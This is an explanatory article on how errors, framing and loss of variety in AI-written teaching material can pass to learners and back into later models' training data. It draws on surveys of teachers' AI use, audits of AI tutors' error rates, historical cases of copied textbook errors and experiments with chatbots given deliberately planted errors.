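# How AI-written teaching materials feed back into what people and later AI models know

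## The loop from model to teaching material to learner and back

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Teachers, publishers and learners now use these programs to produce teaching material, which here means anything made to instruct, including textbook passages, lesson plans, exercises, worked solutions, a chatbot tutor's replies and comments on a pupil's essay. Some of this material contains mistakes, and some favours one view of its subject. A learner who picks up a mistake may repeat it in a forum answer or study notes. Companies that build language models collect such pages from the web, so the mistake can reach a later model and appear again in new lessons.

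People copied one another's teaching errors long before machines could write, so this kind of loop is old. It is unclear how strong the AI version is and whether it carries errors further than textbooks and encyclopaedias did.

### How a language model comes to write falsehoods

A model learns from a body of text called its training corpus. Developers gather most of this text from the web and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training repeats the same steps an enormous number of times. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the penalty would be slightly smaller on another try.

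Suppose a corpus contains the words "the first horses were the size of a" a thousand times, followed by "fox terrier" in 800 cases. The model's average penalty is lowest when it gives "fox terrier" a probability of 0.8. The real size of the first horses does not affect this penalty, so predicting a falsehood scores well if many people have written it down.

Models also state falsehoods that nobody ever wrote. In Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs*, the Oxford computer scientist Ilia Shumailov uses the example of a cat. Nobody knows how to tell a program what a cat is, so developers supply many descriptions of cats and the model extrapolates from them. The extrapolation introduces small errors, so the text sounds plausible but isn't quite right. This matters most for subjects that the training data barely covers. The data may contain only a handful of sentences about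 a minor battle but millions about battles in general, from which the model has learned where a date belongs, so it will supply a date whether or not it has learned the right one. The model can write fluently by drawing on every sentence with a similar structure, but it has to get the facts from the few on the same subject, so fluent prose is no guide to whether a statement is true.

After this first stage, developers train models further by rewarding correct answers, and the strongest models now make far fewer mistakes than earlier ones. But they still make some, and a single model can write so many lessons that even a low error rate can put mistakes in many of them.

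### The steps and the shortcuts

The full loop, for one error, runs like this:

1. A model writes a piece of teaching material that contains the error, and the teacher or publisher passes it on uncorrected.
2. A learner reads the material and believes it.
3. The learner publishes the error, in a forum answer, a blog, an edit to Wikipedia or perhaps, years later, a textbook.
4. A developer collects that page for a training corpus and keeps it after filtering out duplicates and poor text.
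5. A new model learns from the corpus and writes the error into further lessons.

An error can drop out of the loop at any point. Most pupils never publish anything about what they learned, and one page among billions usually has no effect on a model. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026), a conceptual paper on how machine-written wording enters common use, distinguishes generation, selection, uptake and persistence. It argues that generated text changes the surrounding language only if people take it up and keep using it. It adds that some users have much more influence than others, because an institution that writes a phrase into a template or marking rubric keeps it in circulation far longer than a person who uses it once. On that reasoning, a mistake in an examination board's model answers should worry us more than the same mistake in one pupil's chat with a tutor.

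The human half of the loop can also run without the machine half, as when a pupil who learned a wrong rule becomes a teacher and passes it on. Liapis and Panagopoulos treat this social circulation as more basic than the machine half, because what people keep repeating determines what later corpora contain.

AI-written material can reach a model in two ways without passing through a learner. First, when a teacher posts an AI-written worksheet on a lesson-sharing site, software that gathers pages for a training corpus can collect it, whether or not any pupil believed it or even opened it. The second way is retrieval, in which a model looks up documents when it answers. A chatbot with web search can find the worksheet and repeat its error to a pupil in another country without any new training.

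Retrieval can also speed up the loop. Material in a training corpus has to wait until the next model is built, while a search engine may pass it on within days. Corrections also take effect sooner. Once the teacher takes the worksheet down and the search index updates, retrieval no longer finds it, but a model trained on the page keeps whatever it learned.

### What can travel

The loop has so far carried an error, meaning a false statement or an invalid step. For example, a worked algebra solution might start from x² = 3x, divide both sides by x and arrive at x = 3. Dividing by x loses the other solution, x = 0. A pupil meeting quadratic equations for the first time cannot notice this, so the error is inconspicuous. A claim that 3 × 3 = 6 would be a conspicuous error, because the same pupil would probably catch it. Inconspicuous errors probably travel further, because the pupil's own judgement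 is one of the loop's filters and does not catch them.

Framing is harder to catch. It is the use of selection, emphasis and wording to favour one view of a subject while every stated fact is true. A history lesson on the Industrial Revolution can describe the growth of cotton output, the falling price of cloth and the spread of the railways, and give one line to the children who worked in the mills. Another can open with the children and mention the price of cloth only in its last paragraph. A fact-checker would pass both. A pupil who reads only one of them may later express its view of the period in entirely different words, which a search for copied phrases would miss.

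Another problem is homogenization, a loss of variety across explanations or tasks compared with what people would have written. If a model always introduces fractions with a sliced pizza, each lesson may be excellent, but pupils miss the number lines, measuring jugs and bags of sweets that teachers would also have used. A pupil who can't make sense of five thirds of a pizza would have had some chance of seeing five thirds on a ruler. The loss is visible only when someone compares a few hundred lessons.

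Liapis and Panagopoulos attribute this risk to the shared source. People who use the same few models choose from the same limited set of candidates, so their choices tend in the same direction, while scattered human writers invent more independently. The narrowing can also happen inside the models. Leqi Liu, an AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told Science News that a model might keep describing furry cats well but lose its information about hairless ones. Researchers call such losses model collapse when they occur along a series of models that learn from one another's text.

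### The arithmetic of spread

Whether an error dies out or spreads depends on how many new published copies each existing copy produces. Let one published copy lead to m AI-written lessons that contain the error. Each lesson reaches n learners, a share a of them believe it, and each believer publishes w copies. Each lesson also goes online itself d times. One lesson then yields n·a·w copies by way of learners and d copies directly, which gives

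R = m(n·a·w + d)

new copies per old copy. Epidemiologists use the same kind of number for infections, and the threshold is the same. Below 1 the error fades and above 1 it grows.

In one example, every two copies of an error lead to one bad lesson (m = 0.5), a class of thirty reads it (n = 30), eighteen pupils believe the error (a = 0.6), one believer in twenty publishes it (w = 0.05), and nobody posts the lesson itself online (d = 0). The learners add 0.9 copies per lesson, so R = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A hundred copies lead to 45, then to about 20, then 9, and the error dies out. If each lesson instead goes online 1.5 times on average, for example on a sharing site and some schools' pages, R rises to 0.5 × (0.9 + 1.5) = 1.2, and a hundred copies become more than 600 in ten rounds.

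The formula also gives some idea of where a remedy would help. With d = 1.5, halving the share of pupils who believe the error brings R down to 0.975, just under the threshold. If d were above 2, though, the error would spread through the posted lessons alone, even if no pupil ever believed it. To stop it, someone would have to check the lessons before they went online, or keep them out of corpora and search results.

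All of these values are invented, and the most doubtful simplification is treating m as constant. One false page among thousands of correct ones on the same point will probably not change what a model writes. As false pages make up a larger share, each new one may have more effect, until most lessons already contain the error and further copies add little. Developers' filters and readers' corrections would also change m, and it would differ between a model that retrieves pages and one that relies only on its training.

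The formula also leaves out that models may produce the same error afresh, without having encountered it anywhere. If s new copies arise this way in each round and R is below 1, the number of copies per round settles at s/(1 − R), which is about 182 when R = 0.45 and s = 100. An error can therefore stay in circulation for as long as models keep producing it, even when R is below 1. The calculation suits errors better than framing or homogenization, because copies of a false date can be counted, but it isn't clear what would count as a copy of an emphasis, or of an explanation that nobody wrote.

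### Copying before AI

The classic case of textbook copying comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's essay "The Case of the Creeping Fox Terrier Clone", which appeared in the magazine *Natural History* in 1988 and again in his 1991 collection *Bully for Brontosaurus*. The essay is about the statement that the early horse *Hyracotherium*, also known as *Eohippus*, was the size of a fox terrier. Unbound's *The case of the creeping fox terrier clone* recounts that Gould found this comparison in a large proportion of the books he reviewed, then realised that neither he nor anyone he knew had any idea how big a fox terrier was. The books' writers probably didn't know either, which suggested that they had taken the phrase from earlier books.

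Accounts differ on where the comparison began. According to MDWiki's *Eohippus angustidens*, Gould traced the phrase to a widely distributed pamphlet by Henry Fairfield Osborn, a keen fox hunter who could easily have had fox terriers in mind. The blog Skeptophilia traces it to another palaeontologist, O. C. Marsh, who compared the animal to a fox. Both accounts could be right if Osborn changed Marsh's fox to a fox terrier.

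It is less clear how wrong the comparison was. Skeptophilia gives a weight of at most twenty pounds for foxes and fox terriers and closer to sixty for the early horse. But MDWiki gives *Eohippus* a shoulder height of about 30 centimetres, which is shorter than a fox terrier and seems inconsistent with a weight near sixty pounds. Any weight for an extinct horse is an estimate. MacFadden's *Fossil horses from “Eohippus” (Hyracotherium) to Equus* calculated masses for 40 fossil species from their teeth and bones, using equations fitted to living members of the horse genus. The terrier comparison is better evidence of copying than of gross error, because dozens of authors are unlikely to have independently chosen a breed that few of them could picture.

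The phrase was not an isolated lapse. Prothero (2009), a geologist, wrote that textbooks and museum displays endlessly recycle the fossil horses, often with outdated or incorrect information. Publishers Weekly's review of *Bully for Brontosaurus* described Gould's target as publishers who fail to update their books properly between editions. Other sciences have the same problem. In *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision*, Strasburger listed how myths spread in vision research: textbook authors copy from other textbooks, scientists copy from textbooks, Wikipedia takes excerpts from them, and lecturers build their courses on them. He warned that once a myth is in a textbook, it is very hard to remove for good.

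Some of these routes are circular. *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase* traces a wrong description of a gene and its protein that entered biological databases in the early 1990s. Scientific papers repeated the error, and it survived despite evidence against it. Researchers can reconstruct this history because databases and papers are well indexed, unlike teaching material. *Re-evaluating evidence for giant genomes in amoebae* examines inflated estimates of how much DNA certain amoebae carry. It reports that the claim reached popular science magazines and educational material, but that its path there is much harder to trace, partly because school and undergraduate textbooks exist in so many languages and are difficult to get hold of. Errors in human-written teaching material, the baseline for judging AI-written material, are therefore poorly measured.

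Wikipedia made this loop faster. Someone adds a claim without a source, a journalist repeats it without mentioning Wikipedia, and a Wikipedia editor then cites the journalist's article as the source. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this "citogenesis" in 2011.

The BBC's *Alan MacMasters* describes how, in February 2012, a university lecturer warned a class against using Wikipedia as a source and mentioned that a friend had named himself there as the inventor of the toaster. A student called Alex changed the entry to say that Alan MacMasters, the friend sitting next to him, had invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. The *Daily Mirror* then listed the toaster among life-changing British inventions. In 2013 Alex wrote an article on MacMasters, illustrated it with a doctored photograph of himself, and kept adding details he had made up. Media outlets repeated these details, he cited their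 coverage, and, as he told the BBC, "they would become fact".

More than a dozen books named MacMasters as the inventor of the toaster. A Scottish primary school held a day in his memory, when children wrote journal entries about him and painted slices of toast. The hoax lasted until 2022, when a 15-year-old in Kent, whose teacher had mentioned the Wikipedia entry, thought its photograph looked edited and said so on Reddit. Several people replied that they had used the picture in school presentations. Wikipedia's editors nominated the article for deletion within a day. According to the BBC, Frank Shailor submitted the first patent for a commercially successful toaster in 1909, on behalf of General Electric.

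This case contains nearly every step of the loop: a false text, a teacher who trusted it, learners who repeated it, and publications that fed it back to the source. No language model was involved. The error lasted ten years, although anyone could have checked the page, until a clumsy photograph exposed it. Gould's clue also came from clumsiness, in his case a dog breed that authors had copied word for word. A language model that rewrites an old mistake in new words leaves no such clue, and this may be a bigger change than any increase in the number of mistakes.

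AI could also make myths less common in lessons, since a model trained on many sources may leave out a myth that a single textbook repeats. Liapis and Panagopoulos propose measuring AI's contribution as the difference between the language now in circulation and the language that would have circulated without AI. By that measure, an AI-written lesson that compares the first horse's size to a fox terrier's does additional harm only if the teacher's own lesson would have left out the comparison.

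## How much teaching material AI writes, and how often it is wrong

In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), 62% of American schoolteachers said they had used AI to help with any of their work, with a margin of error of five points. The polling company questioned a representative sample of 545 teachers in late April and early May. Those who had used AI then picked from a list the tasks they had used it for. Of these teachers, 69% had made study guides, quizzes or classroom materials (about 43% of all teachers), 52% had written or planned lessons (about 32% of all teachers), and 15% had graded work or written feedback (about 9% of all teachers).

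A teacher who answered yes in this survey could have made one quiz with AI or a hundred. Ipsos also asked teachers how many days of the school week they used AI for planning, other preparation or administration. 44% said none, 22% said one day, and 8% said all five. These answers include paperwork, so fewer teachers than the figures suggest will be making teaching material with AI every week.

Surveys by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation give similar totals. Their report *Teaching for Tomorrow* is based on a web survey of over 2,000 teachers in April 2025. Six in ten had used an AI tool for work that school year, and 32% used one at least weekly (Ash, *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year*). At least once a month, 37% used AI to prepare to teach and 33% to make worksheets or activities. A year later, the total was 59% of school educators (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers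 Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). Education Week's research centre also found no growth over the past year (Langreo, 2026, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*).

Use probably did rise before that. In 2023–24, 25% of English, maths and science teachers surveyed by the research institute RAND said they used AI in planning or teaching, according to CSBA's *Survey highlights how teachers and principals are using AI*. Some of the gap between this and Gallup's 60% must come from the wording, since Gallup counted AI use for any kind of work.

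Surveys run or commissioned by companies with a commercial interest report higher numbers. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) describes a poll by TPT, an online marketplace for schools, of 11,500 educators around the world. The 80% includes 22% who had tried AI once or twice. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), commissioned by IBM, found that 84% of educators had used AI tools. But those educators include administrators, and the figure appears to cover AI use in general, since the report compares it with 65% for parents. The representative surveys are a better guide, though all are American.

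### What the surveys leave out

How much unchecked AI text reaches pupils matters more to the feedback loop than whether a teacher uses AI. The Ipsos questionnaire has no question about this, so a teacher who asks AI for ten quiz questions, throws out four and rewrites two gives the same answer as one who prints all ten.

The time teachers save is indirect evidence of how carefully they check AI's work. One teacher quoted in Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026) said that AI had cut the time needed to write multiple-choice questions from upwards of an hour to five minutes. For a twenty-question quiz, that would leave fifteen seconds per question, including the time to type the request. This is long enough to notice a garbled question but probably too short to work through a problem and check that the marked answer is right. The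 teacher works this fast despite knowing that AI gets things wrong, and warns pupils about it. But 63% of the AI users in the Ipsos survey save two hours a week or less, and another 14% save nothing. They may be editing carefully, or they may just use AI occasionally.

Schools mostly leave individual teachers to check AI-written materials. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, reports on a survey of 2,069 public-school teachers in February and March 2026. It found that 18% had received formal guidance from administrators on using AI, and 34% had received no guidance of any kind. In the Ipsos survey, 72% of the teachers who used AI said it had improved their materials at least a little, but teachers who overlooked errors would have given the same answer.

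Self-reports also miss AI text that teachers don't know about, such as an AI-generated worksheet downloaded from a website. Some of it may be in published books. Osano's *Publishers sound alarm over AI-generated textbooks* reports that Kenyan publishers increasingly encounter authors who rely on AI to generate content. The article doesn't give a count, but a textbook can reach far more pupils than one teacher's worksheet and stay in use for years.

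*More Kids Are Learning to Read on AI-Generated Text* (Schwartz, 2026) describes teachers in American schools who use general chatbots and publishers' own tools to produce reading passages. Some are "decodable" texts, which use only letter patterns a child has already learned, and others retell the same content at several levels of difficulty. The teacher may be the only person who sees such a passage before a six-year-old reads it.

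These figures count people, so they don't measure what share of teaching material a model wrote. If the 43% who have made materials with AI did so for one lesson in fifty, the share would be under 1%. It would be far higher if most of them did so every day.

### Feedback on a statistics exam

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) checked a model's feedback line by line. In January 2024, 70 students at the University of Munich took a 38-question mock exam in introductory statistics. A teaching platform sent each answer to OpenAI's GPT-4, along with the question, the lecturers' solution and the marking guidelines, and GPT-4 wrote a comment for the student. It therefore had to explain a solution it had been given, which should be easier than solving the problem.

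One of the researchers, who also grades the real exam, read all 2,389 comments and flagged anything false or likely to mislead a beginner. A colleague then checked the flagged comments. They found errors in 167 comments, or 7%. The true figure could be a little higher because nobody rechecked the unflagged comments.

The errors fell mostly on the students who most needed help, since 137 of the 167 errors were in replies to wrong answers. The error rate was 11% after the about 1,240 wrong answers and under 3% after the about 1,150 right ones.

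Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students can easily identify from wrong explanations that are worded convincingly. In one easily identified error, the model rejected the answer "0.3021 euros" because the lecturers' solution gave 30 cents. In another, it brought birds and fish into a question about who owned cats or dogs. A student might lose time over these comments but would probably not learn anything false about statistics from them.

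In 30 comments, the model misread a variable in a question on regression, a method for estimating how one quantity changes with another. The variable recorded only whether a household had children, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so its coefficient gives the difference between households with and without children. The model treated the variable as the number of children, which would make the coefficient the effect of each additional child. This interpretation sounds right, so a student just learning to read coefficients has little chance of catching the error. In another 14 comments, the model showed one valid formula for the chi-squared statistic but explained the steps of another.

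The study doesn't count how many errors fall on each side. Adding those 44 comments to 14 others that muddled types of data or correlation measures gives 58, about a third of the total. This is a rough estimate, since a strong student might have noticed some of them.

The version of GPT-4 used dates from June 2023. OpenAI has since released several much stronger generations, up to GPT-6.2 Astra, and a current model would almost certainly do better on the same exam. However, some of the mistakes came from the set-up, such as the cents in the lecturers' solution, and a better model can still receive an ambiguous solution.

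### Chatbots that teachers set up themselves

*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models in ordinary use. Its 900 conversations took place between February 2025 and July 2026 with 35 chatbots that college educators had set up by writing instructions, mostly for their own students. At the end of that period, 30 of the 35 ran on Anthropic's Claude models. The 35 came from a larger set of 217 chatbots, where nearly all the Claude ones used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is weaker than the current Claude Fable 5.2. Earlier conversations may have used even older models.

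Incorrect content appeared in 91 conversations (10.1%), while in 53.8% the chatbot skipped a step that the teacher had required. For example, a teacher might tell a chatbot to ask for the student's own attempt before explaining, but the chatbot explains straight away. An accuracy audit would miss this failure if everything in the explanation was true.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the judging. Two researchers first labelled 45 conversations by hand and settled their disagreements. The model's labels then agreed with theirs at a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That figure pools 29 kinds of failure. At a rate of 10%, only four or five of the 45 conversations would have contained incorrect content, so the check is weak evidence of how well the model detects it. An AI judge would probably also overlook falsehoods that it would have written itself,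 and those are likely to be hard to notice.

Better instructions seem to reduce errors. Liu and colleagues added prompts to ten of the chatbots, including an instruction to base claims on available evidence and check reasoning. They then had 200 college students act as the intended users, half with the original chatbots and half with the modified ones. The same AI judge found incorrect content in 10.3% of conversations with the original chatbots and 2.1% with the modified ones. The modified chatbots gave answers away too early somewhat more often, in 9.8% of conversations compared with 6.0%. Since errors fell this much without a new model, the error rate depends partly on how people set the model up.

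### A tutor that watched the screen

The worst results come from the youngest learners. In classroom sessions in December 2025, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (*Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, 2026) gave 23 German children aged 9 to 13 a voice tutor for Scratch, a language in which children program by fitting coloured blocks together. The tutor, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could hear the child and see the Scratch window. Google has since released the stronger Gemini 4.

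The researchers coded 1,170 spoken replies about the tasks and classed 603 as error-related. In 371 of those (61.5% of the 603 and 32% of all replies), the tutor missed a mistake, and in 48 it reported a mistake that didn't exist. Because these figures count replies, one misplaced block in a child's program counts five times if the tutor overlooked it in five replies. A reply that missed a mistake could still be entirely true, because the tutor was talking about something else. The better figure for false content is therefore 17.0%, the share of replies with a central factual error. Another 19.1% were imprecise or misleading by omission.

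Before the lessons, one of the researchers had tried the tutor in a quiet room on 24 programs with planted mistakes, describing each problem clearly. The tutor missed a mistake in 8 of 51 error-related replies, or 15.7%. The share of central factual errors was 15.3%, almost the same as in class. In class, however, the tutor was about four times as likely to overlook what the child had got wrong. The model's version had changed in between, which makes the comparison less certain. Even so, tests by adults who know what the problem is probably make a tutor look better than it is. Jacobs and colleagues cite an older voice tutor, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that gave pupils aged 14 and 15 incorrect feedback in 119 of 416 cases, or 28.6%.

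The headline rates of 7%, 10% and 17% can't be used to rank the three systems because they measure different things. The first is a share of written comments, the second of whole conversations and the third of spoken replies. A typical conversation in *EduWild* has seven messages, three or four of them from the chatbot. If errors occurred independently in each reply, an error rate of 10% of conversations would correspond to about 3% of replies. The researchers also used different standards for what counts as an error, and Herklotz and colleagues included comments that might only confuse a first-year student.

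### Why one good answer is not enough

A model that answers a question correctly once may still get a close variant of it wrong, which matters most when teachers make material in bulk. Suppose a teacher asks a model for a percentage problem, confirms that it is correct, and then has the model write a different version for each of thirty pupils without checking those versions. If each version has an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance that all thirty are right is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%.

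The same thing happened with real students in the Munich exam. On a question about quartiles, the model used the wrong table in 34 of its comments, nearly half. A lecturer who tested the model on that question once beforehand would have had about an even chance of missing the problem.

Inconsistent errors are harder to find by spot checks, but they may do less harm in the feedback loop. If a model makes the same mistake every time, thousands of classes receive the same false statement, as they would from a textbook error, and later models may be trained on many copies of it. If the model makes the mistake one time in thirty, most pupils get the correct version, and those who compare notes may notice the conflict.

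### The errors that reach the news

In August 2026, Farnsley Middle School in Louisville, Kentucky, sent pupils home with a bound agenda, or school diary, that appeared to contain AI-generated reference pages. Novak (2026) reports in *Which AI Chatbot Did This School Use* that the map called Kentucky "Venecky" and Illinois "Vitoiis". The pages also included an extra planet named Marc and a nonsensical periodic table. Schanie reports in *'Venecky' instead of Kentucky* that a parent found the errors and the school district warned families. The school told pupils to tear out the faulty pages, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 in *肯塔基州中學派發錯誤學生手冊，家長質疑內容由人工智能生成* (2026). Schanie later reported in *New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated agenda* that records showed the school had designed the agenda itself and was one of only three in the district to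 print their own.

The next month, parents in Houston complained about similar faults in classwork. KTRH's *As Schools Lean on Ai, HISD Parents Find ‘Misinformation’ in School Classwork* (2026) mentions a map with misspelled or made-up places, characters whose names changed within a story, and animals that didn't look quite right.

Nearly all of these errors are obvious, and most are in pictures. News reports would show this pattern even if obvious errors were rare, because someone has to notice an error before it can be reported. Any parent can see that "Venecky" is wrong, but hardly any would notice that a regression coefficient describes households with children rather than each additional child, and a newspaper might not print it if they did. Suppose that of 1,000 faulty worksheets, 50 have obvious errors and 950 have subtle ones. If one in ten of the obvious errors and one in a thousand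 of the subtle ones lead to a news story, the news will cover about five obvious errors and one subtle one, though subtle errors make up 95% of the total.

News reports also can't give an error rate, because nobody counts the worksheets that were fine. A run of stories may mean that errors have become more common, that more schools use AI, or that editors publish more of these stories because readers enjoy the maps. Farnsley does show that at least one school distributed material that no one can have read carefully, though its errors were the kind least likely to mislead pupils. It would be more worrying if the same lack of checking applied to pages whose errors are not obvious. Experiments can test whether learners notice those errors themselves.

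### Compared with what?

None of the three audits compared the AI's material with human-written material. Herklotz and colleagues left out the comparison on purpose, because in a course of about 300 students the realistic alternative to AI feedback is no individual feedback. But for a worksheet or a reading passage, the alternative is usually a textbook or something the teacher wrote.

People happened to notice the fox terrier, the recycled fossil horses and the Louisville map, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often textbooks are wrong. To get an error rate, specialists would have to check every statement on a random sample of textbook pages.

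A comparison with textbooks would also need to count errors per statement. If a Munich comment contained ten checkable statements, an error in 7% of comments would mean that about one statement in 140 was wrong. At that rate, a 300-page textbook with twenty statements to a page would contain about 43 errors, and some textbooks may have that many. It is therefore quite possible that GPT-4 in 2024 was at least as accurate per statement as a book the students might have used, but the audits don't show whether it was.

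Even if textbooks and AI comments were wrong equally often, people would correct their mistakes differently. Every copy of a textbook has the same mistake on the same page, so one teacher who finds it can warn a whole class and write to the publisher. Each of the 30 comments about the number of children was shown to only one student, and a researcher found them only by reading all 2,389 comments.

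## Experiments on whether learners take over AI errors

Two experiments from the same conference in July 2025 tested how false information from a computer tutor affects learners, and their results seem to disagree. In one, errors cut learners' accuracy on practice problems by more than half. In the other, learners whose feedback always contained an error still learned more than learners who got no feedback.

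### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying. The 177 participants, college students and other adults, worked through practice problems. They could ask the chatbot for help whenever they wanted, and could also use an online textbook and search engines. A button under each reply let them report a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

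Learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error, even though they were paid to do so, an incentive few pupils have, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Learners who met errors averaged 25 to 30% on the practice problems, compared with 60 to 66% for a group with an error-free chatbot. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and learners' confidence in their own ability.

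It doesn't follow that the other 85% believed what they read. Some may have noticed an error without reporting it, or ignored the reply. The practice scores allow a rough estimate of how many did believe. Suppose that a learner who believes an error always gets the problem wrong, and that everyone else does as well as the error-free group. If a is the share who believe the error, then

accuracy with errors = (1 − a) × accuracy without errors.

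The midpoints of the two ranges, 27.5% and 63%, give a = 0.56, and the ends give values from 0.50 to 0.62. This is the same a as in the formula for how errors spread. The estimate is too low if some people who believed the false replies still got the right answer, and too high if the replies also confused people who didn't believe them.

The estimate also rests on the assumption that the errors caused the whole gap in scores. Li and colleagues describe their setting as quasi-experimental, which normally means that learners were not assigned to conditions purely at random. If struggling learners asked the chatbot more questions and so saw more errors, some of the gap would come from their existing difficulties. The researchers used Bayesian causal inference, a set of statistical methods for separating an effect from such differences between learners, but these methods can adjust only for measured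 differences.

Practice accuracy is also weak evidence of what learners remember. A learner who copies a false formula from the chat window into a problem loses the mark whether or not they remember the formula the next day.

### Feedback that was always wrong

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave them twelve maths problems. One group got no feedback. The other three got feedback from a language model, with errors in none, half or all of the cases, depending on the group. The researchers measured learning gain by subtracting each learner's average pre-test score from their average post-test score. Both tests used the same two questions per lesson.

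Learners whose feedback was always accurate and learners whose feedback always contained an error both gained more than learners without feedback. The learners who always received errors also spent more time on the tasks and reported more confusion than those without feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the inaccuracies, spent longer on the feedback and so thought harder about the mathematics.

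The abstract reports no significant gain for the group with errors in half its feedback. This group matters most for everyday use, because real tutors are wrong some of the time. One possible reason for the result is that learners who get a mixture have to work out which replies to trust, whereas those who find a mistake in every reply soon stop relying on them. The result could also be due to chance. With about 63 people per group, two groups' average gains would have to differ by about 0.35 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

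It is unclear from the study whether learners found the faulty feedback useful, because the abstract contradicts itself. One sentence says that the always-wrong group found its feedback more useful than the other two feedback groups did, but a later sentence says that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. The result for perceived accuracy is clearer. Learners who received more errors thought the feedback was less accurate.

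### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the studies using different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared a chatbot that made errors with one that didn't, while the surprising result from Steinbach and colleagues comes from comparing faulty feedback with no feedback. Faulty help could be worse than accurate help and still better than none, since a comment with one false step may also contain several correct ones.

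The two studies also measured different things. The practice problems in the statistics experiment covered the points on which the chatbot had misinformed people. The maths experiment measured improvement on a few test questions, so learners could raise their scores and still come to believe a false step in the feedback, if those questions didn't involve it. Repeating the same questions makes this problem worse, because the results can't show whether a learner would go wrong on a different one. The repetition doesn't explain why some groups gained more than others, though, since all four groups saw the same questions twice.

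The extra time could explain some of the always-wrong group's gain. To find out, researchers would need another group that spent just as long on the problems without feedback.

People are probably also less likely to take over errors that are easy to notice. Learners in the study by Steinbach and colleagues could tell, on average, that something was wrong with the feedback, while most of the planted statistics errors went unreported. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students similarly reported catching obvious mistakes in familiar subjects and missing subtle ones in complex or unfamiliar subjects.

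People who know the subject can do much better, especially when checking is their only task. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four physics solutions written by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, two of them wrong, and asked whether each was correct. All the students had taken or were taking a relevant course. They accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%) and rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (21.1%). The students were suspicious, but suspicion alone doesn't explain why they rejected wrong solutions much more often than right ones.

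However, prior knowledge doesn't fully explain the maths result. Learners who knew more at the start were better at recognising faulty feedback as inaccurate, but Steinbach and colleagues found no sign that prior knowledge changed how the feedback affected learning. If noticing errors had produced the gain, the learners who were best at noticing them should have gained most. The sample may have been too small to show such a difference, but its absence counts against the researchers' preferred explanation.

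Another possibility is that beginners take in little of an explanation, right or wrong. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports an online experiment in which people who knew little about the subject did not reliably learn more from an explanation of the correct answer than from simply seeing it, although they rated the explanations as more effective. Adding a personalised explanation to a generic one made no detectable difference either. A bad explanation may therefore do little damage, provided the learner sees the right answer somewhere. The statistics chatbot could influence people more, because they asked it for help with a problem they were trying to solve and could use its reply straight away.

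The statistics experiment is better evidence about the feedback loop because it tested learners on the same points that the chatbot got wrong, and the chatbot was probably right often enough to keep their trust.

### Who missed the errors

Li's team asked participants why they had not checked more. Some compared each reply with what they already knew and looked it up only if the two conflicted. This works well for experts, but beginners may know too little to notice a conflict or hold the same misconception themselves. Others assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were, particularly when the topic was new to them. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often.

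People with less experience of chatbots and people whose first language wasn't English were less likely to report errors. Practice scores dropped more for women and for participants who knew less statistics beforehand. Stevens News doesn't explain the difference between women and men. The result for prior knowledge is worrying because learners who know less also need more help, and because most of GPT-4's faulty comments in the Munich statistics exam went to students who had answered wrongly.

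Deutsch and Oca found a seemingly opposite pattern for experience, with students who used AI more often being worse at judging its solutions (a correlation of −0.36). But a correlation among 38 students can't show that heavy use worsens judgement, because students who find physics hard may also use AI more often. The two findings could also both be true, since new users may not know that chatbots make things up, while daily users may have stopped checking for errors.

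### An AI that students expected to be wrong

Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intuition to Understanding*, told 165 undergraduate physics students in advance that their AI could get up to 40% of questions wrong, and that they should treat it as a fallible "Peer", not an authority. The students first took a 30-question test of Newtonian mechanics, then explained their reasoning on the questions they had missed. Half of them discussed each missed question with GPT-4o for three rounds, while the other half discussed a figure from the history of physics. Everyone then took another test with different questions on the same concepts.

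Among the 141 students with valid results, average scores rose from 50.7% to 73.2% in the group that discussed its mistakes, and from 51.5% to 62.7% in the history group. Six physics graduate students graded all 822 conversations about missed questions. The AI explained the key concept wrongly in 11% of the conversations, and nearly 20% contained a definitely false statement. Yet students did about equally well on the matching question in the later test whether the AI had explained the concept clearly or wrongly.

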